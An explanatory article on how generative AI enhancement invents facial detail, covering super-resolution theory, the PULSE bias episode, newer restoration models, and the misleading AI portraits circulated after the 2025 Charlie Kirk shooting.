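# AI-enhanced and AI-reconstructed faces used to identify real people

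## What image enhancement recovers and what it invents

Image enhancement is any processing that makes a picture easier to see or use. Photographers and police laboratories did it long before computers, mostly by adjusting what a camera had captured. Newer tools based on generative AI instead turn a blurred, distant or half-hidden face into a sharp portrait. People have used these portraits to try to identify strangers, including a suspected gunman, masked federal agents and the subjects of police appeals. Whether such a portrait can show who someone is depends on where its detail came from.

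Brightening or enlarging a picture of a face adds no details that the camera did not record, but redrawing it with a generative model does. Suppose a technician has a dark, blurred face from a shop's security camera, 20 pixels wide and 20 high. Brightening it raises the value of every pixel by the same rule, which makes features in shadow visible. The technician can then enlarge the face tenfold in each direction by interpolation, which calculates new pixels from the ones around them. The software fills the gap between a pixel of brightness 40 and one of 80 with values in between, so the enlarged face looks soft. If the technician gives the same small picture to a generative model, a program that has learned from many photographs what faces usually look like, the model produces a sharp portrait with eyelashes, pores and a clean jawline.

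Almost all the pixels in the interpolated face are also new, about ninety-nine in every hundred, so the difference lies in how the software arrived at their values. *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2023), from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for forensic examiners, describes the usual rules. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest recorded pixel. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of four neighbours, and bicubic interpolation uses sixteen. Each rule has its own flaws (jagged blocks in one case, blur and faint halos in another), but every new value comes from recorded ones, and two examiners who apply the same rule with different software should get much the same picture. SWGDE calls it a common misconception that enlarging a picture increases its detail. Processing that adjusts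 or combines recorded pixels by a fixed rule is conventional enhancement.

Generative enhancement sharpens, enlarges or completes a picture by adding detail that a trained model predicts from its prior, which is what it has learned from its training pictures about how faces usually look. *AI Enhancement Isn’t Assistance—It’s Reconstruction, And That Changes Everything*, a column by anlen and Cizek for documentary filmmakers, gives the example of a person filmed forty feet from a security camera. The recording may hold only a few dozen pixels of the face, and the eyelashes and skin texture in the enhanced version come from the model. Eric Yang, who runs the enhancement software company Topaz Labs, told anlen and Cizek that the process synthesises detail rather than finding it, and he cautioned against relying on it for evidence.

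In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (1999) trained an algorithm on frontal pictures of faces and used it to enlarge small face images four to eight times in each direction. They wrote that the extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated". Researchers still use that word for detail in an output that the input does not determine.

A redrawn face is usually only partly invented. The position of the eyes, the hairline and the broad shading may follow the recording, while the eyelids and the corners of the mouth come from the model's prior. Nothing in the finished portrait shows which features came from which source.

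### Too few pixels, or half a face

Two kinds of bad picture turn up again and again when people try to identify a stranger this way. One is the face with too few pixels, because the person stood far from the camera or the camera was poor. The remedy on offer is super-resolution, which produces a picture with more pixels than the original. Alonso-Fernandez, Farrugia and colleagues (2022), in *Super-Resolution for Selfie Biometrics*, set out the standard description of the problem as an equation:

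X = DBY + η

Here Y is the sharp picture an ideal camera would have taken, B is the blur, D is the loss of pixels when the camera samples the scene coarsely, η is random noise, and X is the poor picture actually available. Super-resolution tries to recover Y from X. But blurring and sampling discard information, so many different sharp faces lead to the same X. A method that returns a single sharp face has to choose among them using something other than X, which for a generative tool is the prior.

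The other kind is a face that is partly covered, usually by a mask. The visible part may be perfectly sharp. Inpainting fills the hidden part with generated content, and when the covering is a mask, the result is an AI unmasking. The model can use the eyes, the brow and the outline of the cloth, but the camera did not record the mouth. After a masked immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, social-media users had Grok, the chatbot on X, remove the mask from the agent's image. Cooper and Farid (2026) point out in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* that Grok had no other information about the agent's face.

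A blurred recording still gives a little information about every part of the face, since a wide dark mouth and a narrow pale one usually leave different smudges. A mask hides almost everything about the part it covers, though Cooper and Farid say a close-fitting one may preserve something of the shape beneath.

### When several frames hold more than one

Video is an exception to the rule that enlarging adds no detail. A security camera may film the same face in dozens of frames, and because the person moves slightly between them, the camera's pixels capture slightly different points on the face each time. Software that aligns and merges the frames can therefore recover detail that no single frame contains, and all of it comes from the camera. In the classic procedure described by Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues, software aligns the low-resolution frames on a finer grid, averages them, then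 refines the estimate using the equation above.

Merging video frames is difficult with faces because they turn and change expression, so the frames no longer line up. *Multi-frame super-resolution for face recognition* (2007) describes a method that fits an adjustable model of a face's shape and appearance to each frame and uses the fit to align them. On real outdoor video, the merged face looked better to viewers, and a commercial face recognition system also performed better with it.

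A simpler technique averages several pictures of a person without increasing the resolution, so that passing differences in lighting and head angle cancel out. In *Enhancing CCTV* (2018), Ritchie and colleagues tested it on people, on a smartphone app and on a commercial system that police and forensic services use. In all three experiments, averages of several pixelated pictures led to substantially better recognition than single pixelated pictures did. Somebody must already know that the pictures show the same person, because an average that included a stranger by mistake would blend two faces. Ritchie suggests using the technique when police follow one suspect from camera to camera along a street, in *Combining multiple CCTV images could help catch suspects* (2018), a University of Lincoln announcement.

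The gain is also limited. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues cite a theoretical result that methods of this type can reliably enlarge a picture only about twofold. In tests reported in Baker and Kanade's chapter *Super-Resolution* (2001), large enough enlargements came out overly smooth no matter how many noiseless frames were used. Baker and Kanade then added information from a collection of training pictures, which meant hallucinating detail again.

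### How software compares two faces

Many attempts to identify someone end with a face recognition system, software that scores how alike two faces are. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study for the US government, describes the steps. The software finds the face in the picture, straightens it and shrinks it to a small square, often only 112 pixels on a side. A neural network then converts the square into a list of numbers called a template. The network is trained to produce similar templates for different photographs of one person and dissimilar templates for photographs of different people. Finally, a short piece of code compares two templates and returns a single number, the similarity score.

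ArcFace, the widely used system in Cooper and Farid's work, produces 512 numbers per face, and the researchers scored two faces by the cosine of the angle between their lists. For lists *a* and *b*,

score = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which comes to 1 when the lists point the same way and to 0 when they have nothing in common. Two numbers are enough to see it work: the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. With real photographs, Cooper and Farid found an average of 0.71 for two pictures of the same person and 0.04 for pictures of different people of the same gender and race.

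The operator sets a threshold, and the system declares a match when the score reaches it. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system calls a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it rejects.

Suppose someone tests a system on ten pairs of photographs where both show the same person, and ten pairs where they show different people. Seven of the same-person pairs score above 0.6, and the other three score 0.34, 0.46 and 0.57. Seven of the different-person pairs score below 0.3, and the other three score 0.31, 0.38 and 0.52.

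| Threshold | False match rate | Non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% (3 of 10) | 0% |
| 0.4 | 10% (1 of 10) | 10% (1 of 10) |
| 0.6 | 0% | 30% (3 of 10) |

The software is equally good in every row. The operator has only chosen which mistake to make more often.

Police face the same choice when they set the threshold for a face match. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the UK government's National Physical Laboratory tested the software behind the Police National Database on mostly good photographs, against about 180,000 reference faces. With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 99.91% of searches for people who were in the collection. At a threshold of 0.9, that fell to 91.9%, but no search for an absent person produced a false candidate. At 0.8, searches for absent people produced false candidates 0.4% of the time for Black men and 9.9% of the time for Black women.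 According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs had raised the threshold after an earlier review by the laboratory, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

The National Academies warn against reading a similarity score of 0.71 as a 71% chance that two faces belong to one person. Each developer uses its own scale, and one scale goes up to 19,000. A low score may mean that the photographs show different people or just that one of them is bad.

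### Searching a database

In a police search, the picture of the unknown person is the probe image, and the collection of known faces is the gallery. The system compares the probe with every face in the gallery and ranks the results. Larger galleries produce more false matches. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, a single probe would yield about eighteen false matches in a gallery of 180,000 people that doesn't include the person pictured.

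Criminal investigators commonly search without a minimum similarity score. The National Academies explain that the system then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, whether or not the person is in the gallery. A probe image with an invented mouth therefore still returns a ranked list of the people who most resemble the altered face. For this reason US guidance treats a result only as an investigative lead, which does not by itself justify an arrest. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House science office, advises police never to use search results as the sole basis for identification or probable cause.

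A picture that looks better after enhancement may not work better in a face search. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), guidance that the US standards institute posted for examiners, gives an example involving a security-camera picture. A search with the original picture returned the right man's mugshot with a low score. After a generative tool sharpened the picture, changing the shape of the mouth and adding detail around the eyes, his mugshot no longer appeared in the results. This is a single example, and the guidance acknowledges that processing may sometimes bring the right person onto the list. In either case, it tells examiners to compare every candidate with the original picture.

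People and face recognition software rely on different details. A system that shrinks each face to 112 pixels a side loses pores and single hairs, so the texture that makes a redrawn portrait convincing to a person may have little effect on the system's score. The National Academies note that human examiners want fine detail because a mark that is visible in one photograph and missing from the other can rule out a suspect. A generative tool can corrupt that evidence by smoothing away a scar or adding a mole where there was only noise.

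### From a likeness to a name

A brightened or interpolated frame can support the claim that a picture shows what the camera recorded, if the examiner has kept the original and can say what was done to the copy. On its own, a generated portrait can support only the weaker claim that the picture shows someone who might look like the person. How much that claim is worth depends on how closely the tool's portraits tend to resemble the real people they are meant to depict, which researchers can measure.

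Even a sharp, unaltered photograph does not establish who someone is until somebody compares the face with a known one, and a careful investigator will also want other evidence, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or a witness who knows the person. When AI-made faces have misled people, both after shootings and in police work, the usual mistake has been to go from saying that a face might look like the person to saying that it is the person, often without noticing the change.

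## PULSE (2020): why one blurred face fits many people

In June 2020 a research system called PULSE turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp portrait of a white man. PULSE looks for a realistic face that matches the pixelated picture when shrunk, and the faces of people who look nothing alike can match the same picture. Its makers had already warned that nobody could use it to identify a real person. Newer tools have the same problem whenever the starting picture has lost enough detail.

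### How PULSE finds a face

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) addresses a fault in earlier super-resolution programs. Those programs were trained on pairs of small and large pictures to minimize the average pixel-by-pixel difference between their output and the large picture. When several sharp faces fit the same small picture, a soft-looking blend of them all gives the lowest average error.

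The Duke University team started instead with StyleGAN, an NVIDIA program that draws only sharp faces. It turns a list of random numbers into a photorealistic face of someone who does not exist. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one neural network draws faces while a second learns to tell them from photographs. Training continues until the second network can no longer tell the difference.

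PULSE starts with a random list of numbers, which StyleGAN turns into a face. It shrinks that face to the size of the blurred input, measures the difference between the two small pictures, and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. A hundred rounds took about five seconds on one graphics processor and could turn a 16 × 16 pixel input into a 1024 × 1024 portrait. PULSE uses the blurred picture only to check the result of each round, so every pixel of the portrait comes from StyleGAN.

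Forty people used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate faces that various methods had enlarged eightfold in each direction. PULSE averaged 3.60, close to the 3.74 for real high-resolution photographs and well above the 2.92 of the next best method. Bicubic interpolation averaged 1.34. In an appendix, Menon and colleagues also measured how closely each enlargement matched the original photograph, pixel by pixel. Bicubic interpolation scored 23.40 decibels and PULSE 22.01, where a higher number means a closer match. They gave these figures only for completeness, since PULSE did not aim at pixel accuracy, which is also a crude measure of likeness. Still, by that measure the soft bicubic enlargements were closer to the original photographs than PULSE's portraits, which raters scored almost as highly as real photographs.

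### A white Barack Obama

VICE's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* reported that the Obama portrait came from Face Depixelizer, an online tool built on PULSE, and described the pixelated input as still recognisable. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) reported that pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also produced white-looking faces. Robert Osazuwa Ness, a research engineer, got similar results when he ran the code on photographs of himself and Ocasio-Cortez, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

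Within days, the Duke team wrote on GitHub that PULSE did seem to produce white faces much more often than faces of people of colour, probably because of the pictures used to train StyleGAN. They added a section on bias to the paper, along with a model card, a standard summary of what a model is for and where it fails.

Duke University's original announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020), already said that the system could not identify people or turn an unrecognisable security-camera photograph into a clear image of a real person. But a caption on the same page says the portraits "might differ subtly from the real person", which could lead readers to mistake them for near-likenesses. After the tool went viral, the team published a longer warning, as Zentralwerkstatt's *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution* points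 out. In a note on the page for the *PULSE* code, they called identifying blurred people with it "impossible" because it makes faces of people who do not exist. The model card says the face version is purely an art project and unsuitable for identification.

The model card also includes the broader claim that PULSE demonstrates that face recognition from blurry pictures is impossible. The Obama picture is evidence against that, because people who knew his face recognised him in the pixelated input but not in the sharp version. A few pixels can be enough to choose among familiar faces, even when they are too few to reconstruct an unknown one.

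### Counting the faces that fit

A 16 × 16 greyscale picture consists of 256 pixel values, and a 1024 × 1024 one consists of 1,048,576. If each pixel in the small picture is the average of a 64 × 64 block in the large one, each average gives one equation with 4,096 unknowns. Anyone trying to recover the large picture therefore has 256 equations for over a million unknowns. Colour triples both numbers, so it doesn't help. PULSE shrinks its faces with a weighted average instead of a plain one, but the numbers of equations and unknowns are the same.

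A block of just four pixels shows what averaging loses. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), these blocks all shrink to the same grey:

| Top row | Bottom row | What it might show | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 100, 100 | plain skin in shadow | 100 |
| 160, 40 | 160, 40 | the edge between skin and hair | 100 |
| 130, 130 | 130, 10 | a dark mole on lighter skin | 100 |

If each pixel can take any whole value from 0 to 255, 8,752,741 different blocks of four pixels average exactly 100. The average alone is not enough to tell which of them was in the original image.

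Almost all combinations of a million pixels look like static, however, so the count alone doesn't prove that more than one *face* fits. Faces are far more constrained, and StyleGAN normally generates each one from a list of 512 numbers. Menon and colleagues found that this range of faces was too narrow to match their inputs well, so they allowed eighteen such lists, 9,216 numbers in all, and penalized differences between the lists to keep the results looking like faces.

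Starting from different random points, PULSE produced visibly different faces that all shrank to the same small picture. Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with AI, told The Verge that there were probably millions of faces behind one pattern of pixels, all equally correct. The small picture rules out many faces, such as those with a beard where the chin is pale, but it leaves too many to single out a person.

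### How a common face beats the true one

When many faces fit, the choice among them depends on the prior. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

P(face | blurred picture) ∝ P(blurred picture | face) × P(face)

The first factor on the right measures how well a face fits the recording. The second, the prior, measures how common such a face is in the model's training data. If two faces fit the recording equally well, the more common one is more probable, and it can be more probable even when it fits less well.

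*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with cats and dogs. Suppose that 80% of pictures show dogs and the rest show cats, and that a cat picture is twice as likely as a dog picture to produce a particular blurred image. Multiplying each animal's share by its relative likelihood gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for dogs and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for cats, so the chance that the blurred image shows a dog is 0.8/1.2, or two thirds. A program that always picks the more likely animal will draw a dog, and it will do so for every blurred image if none favours a cat by more than two to one.

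They then ran the experiment with PULSE, using a generator they had trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. They tested it on 500 dog pictures and 125 cat pictures, the same mix, each shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. PULSE turned 101 of the 125 cats into dogs, but only 10 of the 500 dogs into cats. With a generator trained on 80% cats, it turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and one of 500 cats into a dog.

StyleGAN has a similar imbalance in the human faces it generates. Menon and colleagues cite a study by Salminen and others in which 72.6% of those faces looked white and 10.1% looked Black. The Duke team had not noticed the effect in their own tests, which used a standard collection of celebrity photographs that is almost 90% white.

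Klingemann blamed the search more than the training pictures, because a different search gave him more varied faces from the same StyleGAN and the same pixelated Obama. The Duke team tested several such explanations. They tried many more random starting points and a different constraint on the search, and neither seemed to matter. They also checked how often PULSE found any face that matched the input when shrunk, using 100 people from each group in a more balanced collection. The rate was 79.2% for Black faces, 83.4% for white faces and 90.2% for Latino faces, differences they considered too small to explain the pattern. But success here means only that PULSE found *some* matching face, which could be that of a different person of a different race. The first public version of the code also returned a picture when the search had failed, so some early portraits may not even have matched their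 inputs.

The experiment with cats and dogs suggests that both sides were partly right. Jalal and colleagues kept the skewed training pictures but replaced the search with one that picks a candidate at random, in proportion to its probability. The number of cats turned into dogs fell from 101 to 70, while the number of dogs turned into cats rose from 10 to 59. So the original search had made the imbalance worse, but with the skewed data, more than half the cats still became dogs. The fairer method also made more mistakes overall, 129 against 111.

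### Realism against accuracy

PULSE scored well for realism and badly for pixel accuracy. Blau and Michaeli (2017) had already proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that some conflict between the two is unavoidable. They define *distortion* as the average difference between restored pictures and the originals, and *perceptual quality* as how closely the statistics of restored pictures as a whole match those of real ones. If the statistics are identical, even an ideal observer would tell real pictures from restored ones correctly only half the time.

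This second definition does not depend on whether a picture shows the right thing. A program that discarded the blurred input and returned a random photograph of a stranger would have perfect perceptual quality.

Blau and Michaeli then ask how realistic the output can be if the average distortion may not exceed some limit D:

P(D) = min *d*(real pictures, restored pictures), subject to average distortion ≤ D

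Here *d* measures the statistical distance between the two collections, so a lower P means more realism. They prove that P(D) never rises as D grows. A method already at the limit can therefore become more realistic only by becoming less accurate. For most common choices of *d* the curve is also convex, so the last gains in realism require the largest losses of accuracy. The proof assumes that the recording has lost information. It holds for any measure of distortion, so it would still apply if likeness were measured by a face recognition score instead of by pixels, although the trade-off might be milder. The steepness of the curve depends on how much information the recording has lost.

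For squared error, they also prove that perfect realism never requires more than twice the smallest possible error. A pixel from the four-pixel block shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the recording leaves two equally likely values for the pixel, 40 and 160. Guessing 100 every time gives an error of 60, or 3,600 when squared, which is the lowest possible average. But the real pixel is never 100, so the result looks blurred and grey. Picking 40 or 160 at random always gives a realistic value. Half the picks are correct and half are wrong by 120, or 14,400 when squared, so the average is 7,200, twice the minimum.

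Choosing the single most probable picture avoids a mushy result, but the choice still depends on how common each picture was to begin with. Blau and Michaeli added random noise to a collection of handwritten digits in which one picture in eleven was blank. As the noise grew, this method returned more and more blanks, because no particular drawing of a digit was as common as the blank.

These theorems are about averages over many pictures, so they can't be used to work out how wrong a particular portrait is. They also apply to more than blurring. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) surveys later work that builds on them to study compression, where shrinking a picture's file also discards information and a decoder has to make up for the loss.

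### Realism and invented detail

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, connected realism more directly to hallucination. Their starting point is how widely the possible originals vary once the blurred picture is known. They call this the inherent uncertainty and define it as

N(X|Y) = (1/2πe) · exp(2*h*(X|Y)/*d*)

where X is the original, Y the blurred picture, *h* the entropy (a measure of spread) and *d* the number of values in the picture. For a single value that follows a bell curve, N is simply the variance. They then apply the same formula to the error, the difference between the restored picture and the original, and use its spread as their measure of hallucination.

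They prove that this spread can never fall below the inherent uncertainty, that the minimum rises as the output becomes more realistic, and that perfect realism requires at least double the inherent uncertainty. The minimum doubles because a perfectly realistic restoration is a second draw from the same set of possible faces as the true one, made without knowing which was true. The error combines the uncertainty of both draws.

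The result depends on a stricter definition of realism than Blau and Michaeli's. For each blurred picture, the restored faces must vary in the same way as the real faces that could have produced it. For one family of statistical distances, Cohen and colleagues proved only lower and upper bounds on the minimum spread, and they conjecture that bounds of the same form hold for other distances. They tested enlargement and inpainting models on ordinary photographs, not specifically faces, and none achieved both high realism and low uncertainty. Because entropy is hard to estimate for whole pictures, they measured an upper bound on it instead.

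If the recording has lost no information, the inherent uncertainty is zero, and doubling it still gives zero. A tool working on a slightly soft photograph can produce a portrait that is both realistic and faithful. As the recording gets worse, making the portrait realistic adds more error, and this is also when people most want the tool.

### Who bears the errors

Errors about a person's race or sex also raise the question of what a fair method would do. One requirement is that it should depict people as members of their own group at the same rate for every group, for example drawing women as women as often as it draws men as men. Another is that the portraits as a whole should have the same mix of groups as the people in the original photos. Jalal and colleagues prove that no method can meet both requirements if one group forms a majority and the blur sometimes makes it indistinguishable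 from the others.

If there are 80 dogs and 20 cats and the tool gets 10% of each wrong, 8 dogs become cats and 2 cats become dogs. The mix in the portraits changes to 74 dogs and 26 cats.

The first requirement also depends on how the groups are defined. If the tool reconstructs a South Asian man as East Asian, that counts as correct when the groups are "White" and "Asian", but as an error when they are "White", "South Asian" and "East Asian". Jalal and colleagues prove that no method can have equal success rates for every group under both groupings unless it can always tell the subgroups apart.

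They therefore recommend the random method from their cat and dog experiment, known as posterior sampling. It is the only method whose mix of possible portraits matches the mix of possible people for every blurred picture, however people are divided into groups. Blau and Michaeli also use it to reach perfect realism at twice the smallest possible squared error. The proof assumes an exact model of how common each face is and how the camera degraded it, which real systems only approximate.

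Even then the method equalises the number of errors, not the rate. It misdrew 70 cats, which was 56% of the cats, and 59 dogs, which was 12% of the dogs. Jalal and colleagues mention as a benefit that users who feel a portrait misrepresents them can run the tool again. An investigator with a suspect in mind could also rerun it until the portrait looked like the suspect.

### Face restoration in 2025 and 2026

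Most newer systems use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures, and they stay closer to the input than PULSE did. When researchers degrade a photograph themselves, they can compare the restored face with the original. *HDRFace* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this for 3,000 faces, measuring the angle between the ArcFace lists for the restored face and the original, where zero would mean identical lists. Its best version averaged 30.12 degrees, compared with 35.71 for the method it builds on and 55.22 for the weakest of the older diffusion methods. As cosine scores, these are about 0.86, 0.81 and 0.57.

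HDRFace first restores the face with one model. A second network then extracts detailed visual features from both the blurred input and this first attempt to guide a final model. Wang and colleagues also trained the best-scoring version with an identity constraint, a penalty whenever ArcFace scored the restored face as unlike the original. Part of the gain may therefore be specific to ArcFace. The scores also can't be compared with the 0.71 that Cooper and Farid found for two photographs of the same person, because here the original and the restored face share pose, lighting and expression.

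In severe failure cases shown in the appendix, the input still showed the pose and layout of the face but had lost the outlines of the eyes, the wrinkles and the texture of the beard. HDRFace returned plausible faces with slightly shifted eye shapes, overly smooth skin and wrong earrings or hair. In one case it preserved the overall identity but invented the fringe, the corners of the eyes and the alignment of the teeth. Wang and colleagues consider such failures rare but accept that "no representation can uniquely recover details that are completely absent from the observation". They add that a confident mistake in the first restoration can carry over into the final portrait, and that the system doesn't estimate how uncertain each region is.

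They could find these mistakes because they had the originals. Invented detail is hard to detect without an original. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a circular problem in which researchers need labelled examples to study hallucinations, but labelling requires experts, who often disagree about what counts as one.

In *Bridging Information Asymmetry*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026) address a different weakness, which is that a tool may return a new face each time it runs on the same input. They argue that relying on a generative model's prior "merely shifts" the problem, since many faces still fit the input. Their system, Pref-Restore, first converts the blurred picture and a text description into a compact summary meant to specify the identity. It then trains the image generator with a reward for visual quality and faithfulness to the face. They report better identity scores and less variation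 between runs.

More consistent output is useful for restoring an old portrait, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, because a tool could return the same wrong face every time. The identity constraints in both systems also work by comparing the output with the true face during training. When someone uses the finished tool on a stranger, there is no true face to compare with, so the constraints affect the result only through what the model learned in training.

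### What a reference photograph presupposes

Other methods accept a second, clear photograph of the same person, which supplies real information about the face. For example, someone restoring a damaged picture of a grandmother can add a good one from the same decade, so the tool can copy the shape of her mouth instead of guessing it. Yao and colleagues note that such photographs are rarely available.

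When a suspect is unknown, an investigator has to guess who he is before choosing a reference photograph. If the guess is wrong, the tool will tend to give the wrong man's features to the figure in the recording. The resulting portrait will seem to confirm the guess, and other people may mistake it for evidence from the camera.

An investigator who has a photograph of a candidate can shrink and blur it to match the recording, then compare the two without reconstructing a face. If the lighting and head angle are similar, a clear mismatch counts against the candidate. A match means only that the candidate is one of the many people who fit the recording.

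### Would a better model solve the problem?

A better model would solve part of the problem. HDRFace and the methods it beat received the same degraded pictures, so its gains show that the older methods had missed usable information or had poorer priors. Future models will probably recover more from the faint traces in a blurred recording, and several video frames give them more information than one.

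Suppose that two men who look different give the same 256 values when a distant camera films them. No program can tell from those values which man was there. If it returns one portrait, the portrait is wrong for at least one of them. If it picks at random, its chances of being right about each man add up to at most 100%. A larger model or more training pictures cannot change that. In real recordings the values would differ slightly, but the men are still indistinguishable when the difference is smaller than the camera's random noise. A mask causes the same problem for most of the mouth, even in a sharp photograph.

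A better prior can still raise the average score. If one man has a much more common kind of face than the other, a better model will learn to choose that face. It will be right more often overall, but wrong every time the camera records the other man.

Several candidate portraits would be more informative than one. Wang and colleagues suggest generating several inside their system and choosing among them or combining them, but a tool could also show them all. If twenty candidates share a jawline but differ in the mouth, the recording probably constrains the jaw and not the mouth. This check still depends on the prior, since a generator that rarely produces Black faces could return twenty white men for a pixelated Obama.

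## The Charlie Kirk shooting photographs (2025)

On 10 September 2025 a gunman shot and killed Charlie Kirk, co-founder of the conservative group Turning Point USA, as he spoke at Utah Valley University in Orem. The FBI asked the public to identify a man photographed in a cap and sunglasses. By then, five years after PULSE, anyone with a phone could ask a chatbot to sharpen a face, and social-media users replied with sharp portraits made with Grok and ChatGPT. A sheriff's office shared one of them. After an arrest, other people used the portraits to argue that police had the wrong man.

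### From the first photographs to the arrest

The FBI released its first photographs at 9:48 a.m. local time on 11 September, according to CBS News' *Timeline of the fatal shooting of Charlie Kirk* (2025). The two pictures came from security cameras. The face was blurred, and a cap and sunglasses hid part of it, both faults that people ask generative tools to repair. An hour later the FBI offered up to $100,000 for information.

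Altered versions soon appeared in the replies. By 3:26 p.m. Utah time, Peters (2025), a reporter at The Verge, had collected several, some apparently made with Grok and others with ChatGPT. One showed a different shirt and an exaggerated chin.

At 6:17 p.m. officials released more photographs, which showed the man more clearly, though still in the cap and sunglasses. *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025), a fact check by the German broadcaster DW, counts six security-camera images released before the arrest, only one of which shows the face from the front. In *FBI releases new video of suspect in Charlie Kirk assassination* (2025), the news agency AP called the later photographs "new and enhanced" but did not explain what, if anything, officials had done to them. People were also using "enhanced" to describe the chatbots' portraits.

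Also on 11 September, the Washington County Sheriff's Office, some 250 miles from the campus, posted a portrait made with Grok on Facebook, calling it a "Much clearer image of the suspect compared to others" in the media. Users shared the post more than 1,000 times while the search was still on, according to *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*, from Utah's FOX 13 News. The office later added a note that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced. When a commenter asked why it was still up, the office replied that government agencies were discouraged from deleting posts.

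That evening Tyler Robinson, a 22-year-old from the same county, surrendered at the same sheriff's office. KSL's *Sheriff describes peaceful surrender of man accused of killing Charlie Kirk* reports that he arrived by 9 p.m. The FBI's director said he was taken into custody at 10 p.m., and Utah's governor, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), said around 11 p.m. Deputies waited with Robinson for a couple of hours until state and federal officers came, which may explain the different times. The governor announced the arrest at 8:13 the next morning.

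The Salt Lake Tribune's *How Tyler James Robinson’s parents recognized their son* (2025) reports, citing the charging documents, that Robinson's mother thought a photograph released by law enforcement looked like her son. His father agreed, and also thought the rifle police had described matched one he had given his son. According to the documents, Robinson then implied to his parents that he was the shooter. A blurred picture was enough for someone who knew the face well, as the pixelated image of Obama had been, but his parents also had the rifle and their conversations with him to go on.

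### What the tools changed

Several fact checks compare the generated versions with the FBI's pictures. They include PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*, Miller's *FBI Did NOT Release This High-Resolution Video of Person Sought* (2025), and Atkinson's *Charlie Kirk shooting sparks wave of online falsehoods* (2025), written for the Australian news agency AAP. The differences below come from more than one generated picture.

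| Feature | FBI pictures | Generated versions | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | US flag and what seems to be an eagle | White patch with random shapes | PolitiFact |
| Sunglasses | Black | Black, but a different shape | PolitiFact |
| Nose and lips | Grainy | Altered shapes | Atkinson |
| Face and shoulders | Grainy | Rounder | Miller |
| Skin | Grainy | Waxy, without wrinkles | DW |
| Left wrist | No watch | A watch | FOX 13 News |
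| Shoes | Black with white laces | Black with black laces | FOX 13 News |
| Bystander | In a light shirt, on the stairs in front of the man | In black trousers, directly behind him | DW |

The shirt was one of the better clues. Utah's public safety chief said the man's "distinct clothing" could help people identify him, Good Morning America reported. A friend who had seen the shirt's flag and eagle might have recognised them, but not a white patch with random shapes.

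Viewers could also use the clothing to judge the face. On 11 September they had no clear photograph of the suspect to compare with the portraits, but they could compare the shirt in the portraits with the shirt in the original images. If a tool had changed a flag that the camera recorded, there was little reason to trust how it drew the mouth.

The blur does not explain all of these errors. PULSE required its portrait to match the input when shrunk, and a picture that moves a bystander from in front of a man to behind him would fail that test. The chatbots seem to have drawn a new scene loosely based on the original, so they could lose information that the FBI's pictures contained.

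The invented faces also differed from one another. CBS News, in a separate analysis of false claims about the shooting, described one that looked much older than 22. When a user asked Grok to enhance one of the pictures, it returned a man resembling Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president at the time. PolitiFact asked Krystyna Sikora, a research analyst at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, why Grok did so badly. Sikora said that models repeat patterns and biases from their training pictures, and that those trained on poor pictures produce over-smoothed results. Her explanation accounts for the waxy skin better than for the resemblance to Maduro. Perhaps a president's face has an outsized influence on the model because it appears in a great many news photographs, but this is a guess.

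One account, ProjectConstitution, posted a sharp video of the man instead of a still image, under the words "BREAKING: FBI Names PERSON OF INTEREST" and with the FBI's real tip line number. Miller found that the video had a made-up shirt graphic and footsteps that sounded like boots or hard shoes, although the man in the FBI's pictures seems to be wearing sneakers.

### A watermark on an official post

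The picture on the sheriff's Facebook page carried a visible Grok watermark. *Computer, Enhance*, an article in the newsletter The Present Age, cites a KUTV report in which a sergeant said that the sheriff himself had posted it "in an attempt to be helpful". The newsletter suggests that he also made it. Other police departments have generated such portraits themselves, but the evidence suggests that the sheriff did not, since CBS News describes the post as a repost and DW found the same picture several times on X.

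The sheriff's reasons for trusting the picture are not on record, so any explanation is partly inference. His caption suggests that he took it for a better copy of the FBI's photograph. Someone who believes that software can recover a face from a blur would not see a Grok watermark as a warning, because it shows which program processed the picture but not whether the program brightened the face or made it up.

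The correction had the same weakness. According to the newsletter, it described the picture as "denoised at a minimum". Denoising means removing grain from a recording, so the phrase implies that the real face is still underneath. In the wording FOX 13 News quoted, the office warned that AI might distort the glasses and the shirt designs and make the skin look waxy, but it did not mention the nose, mouth or face shape, which people use to tell one man from another.

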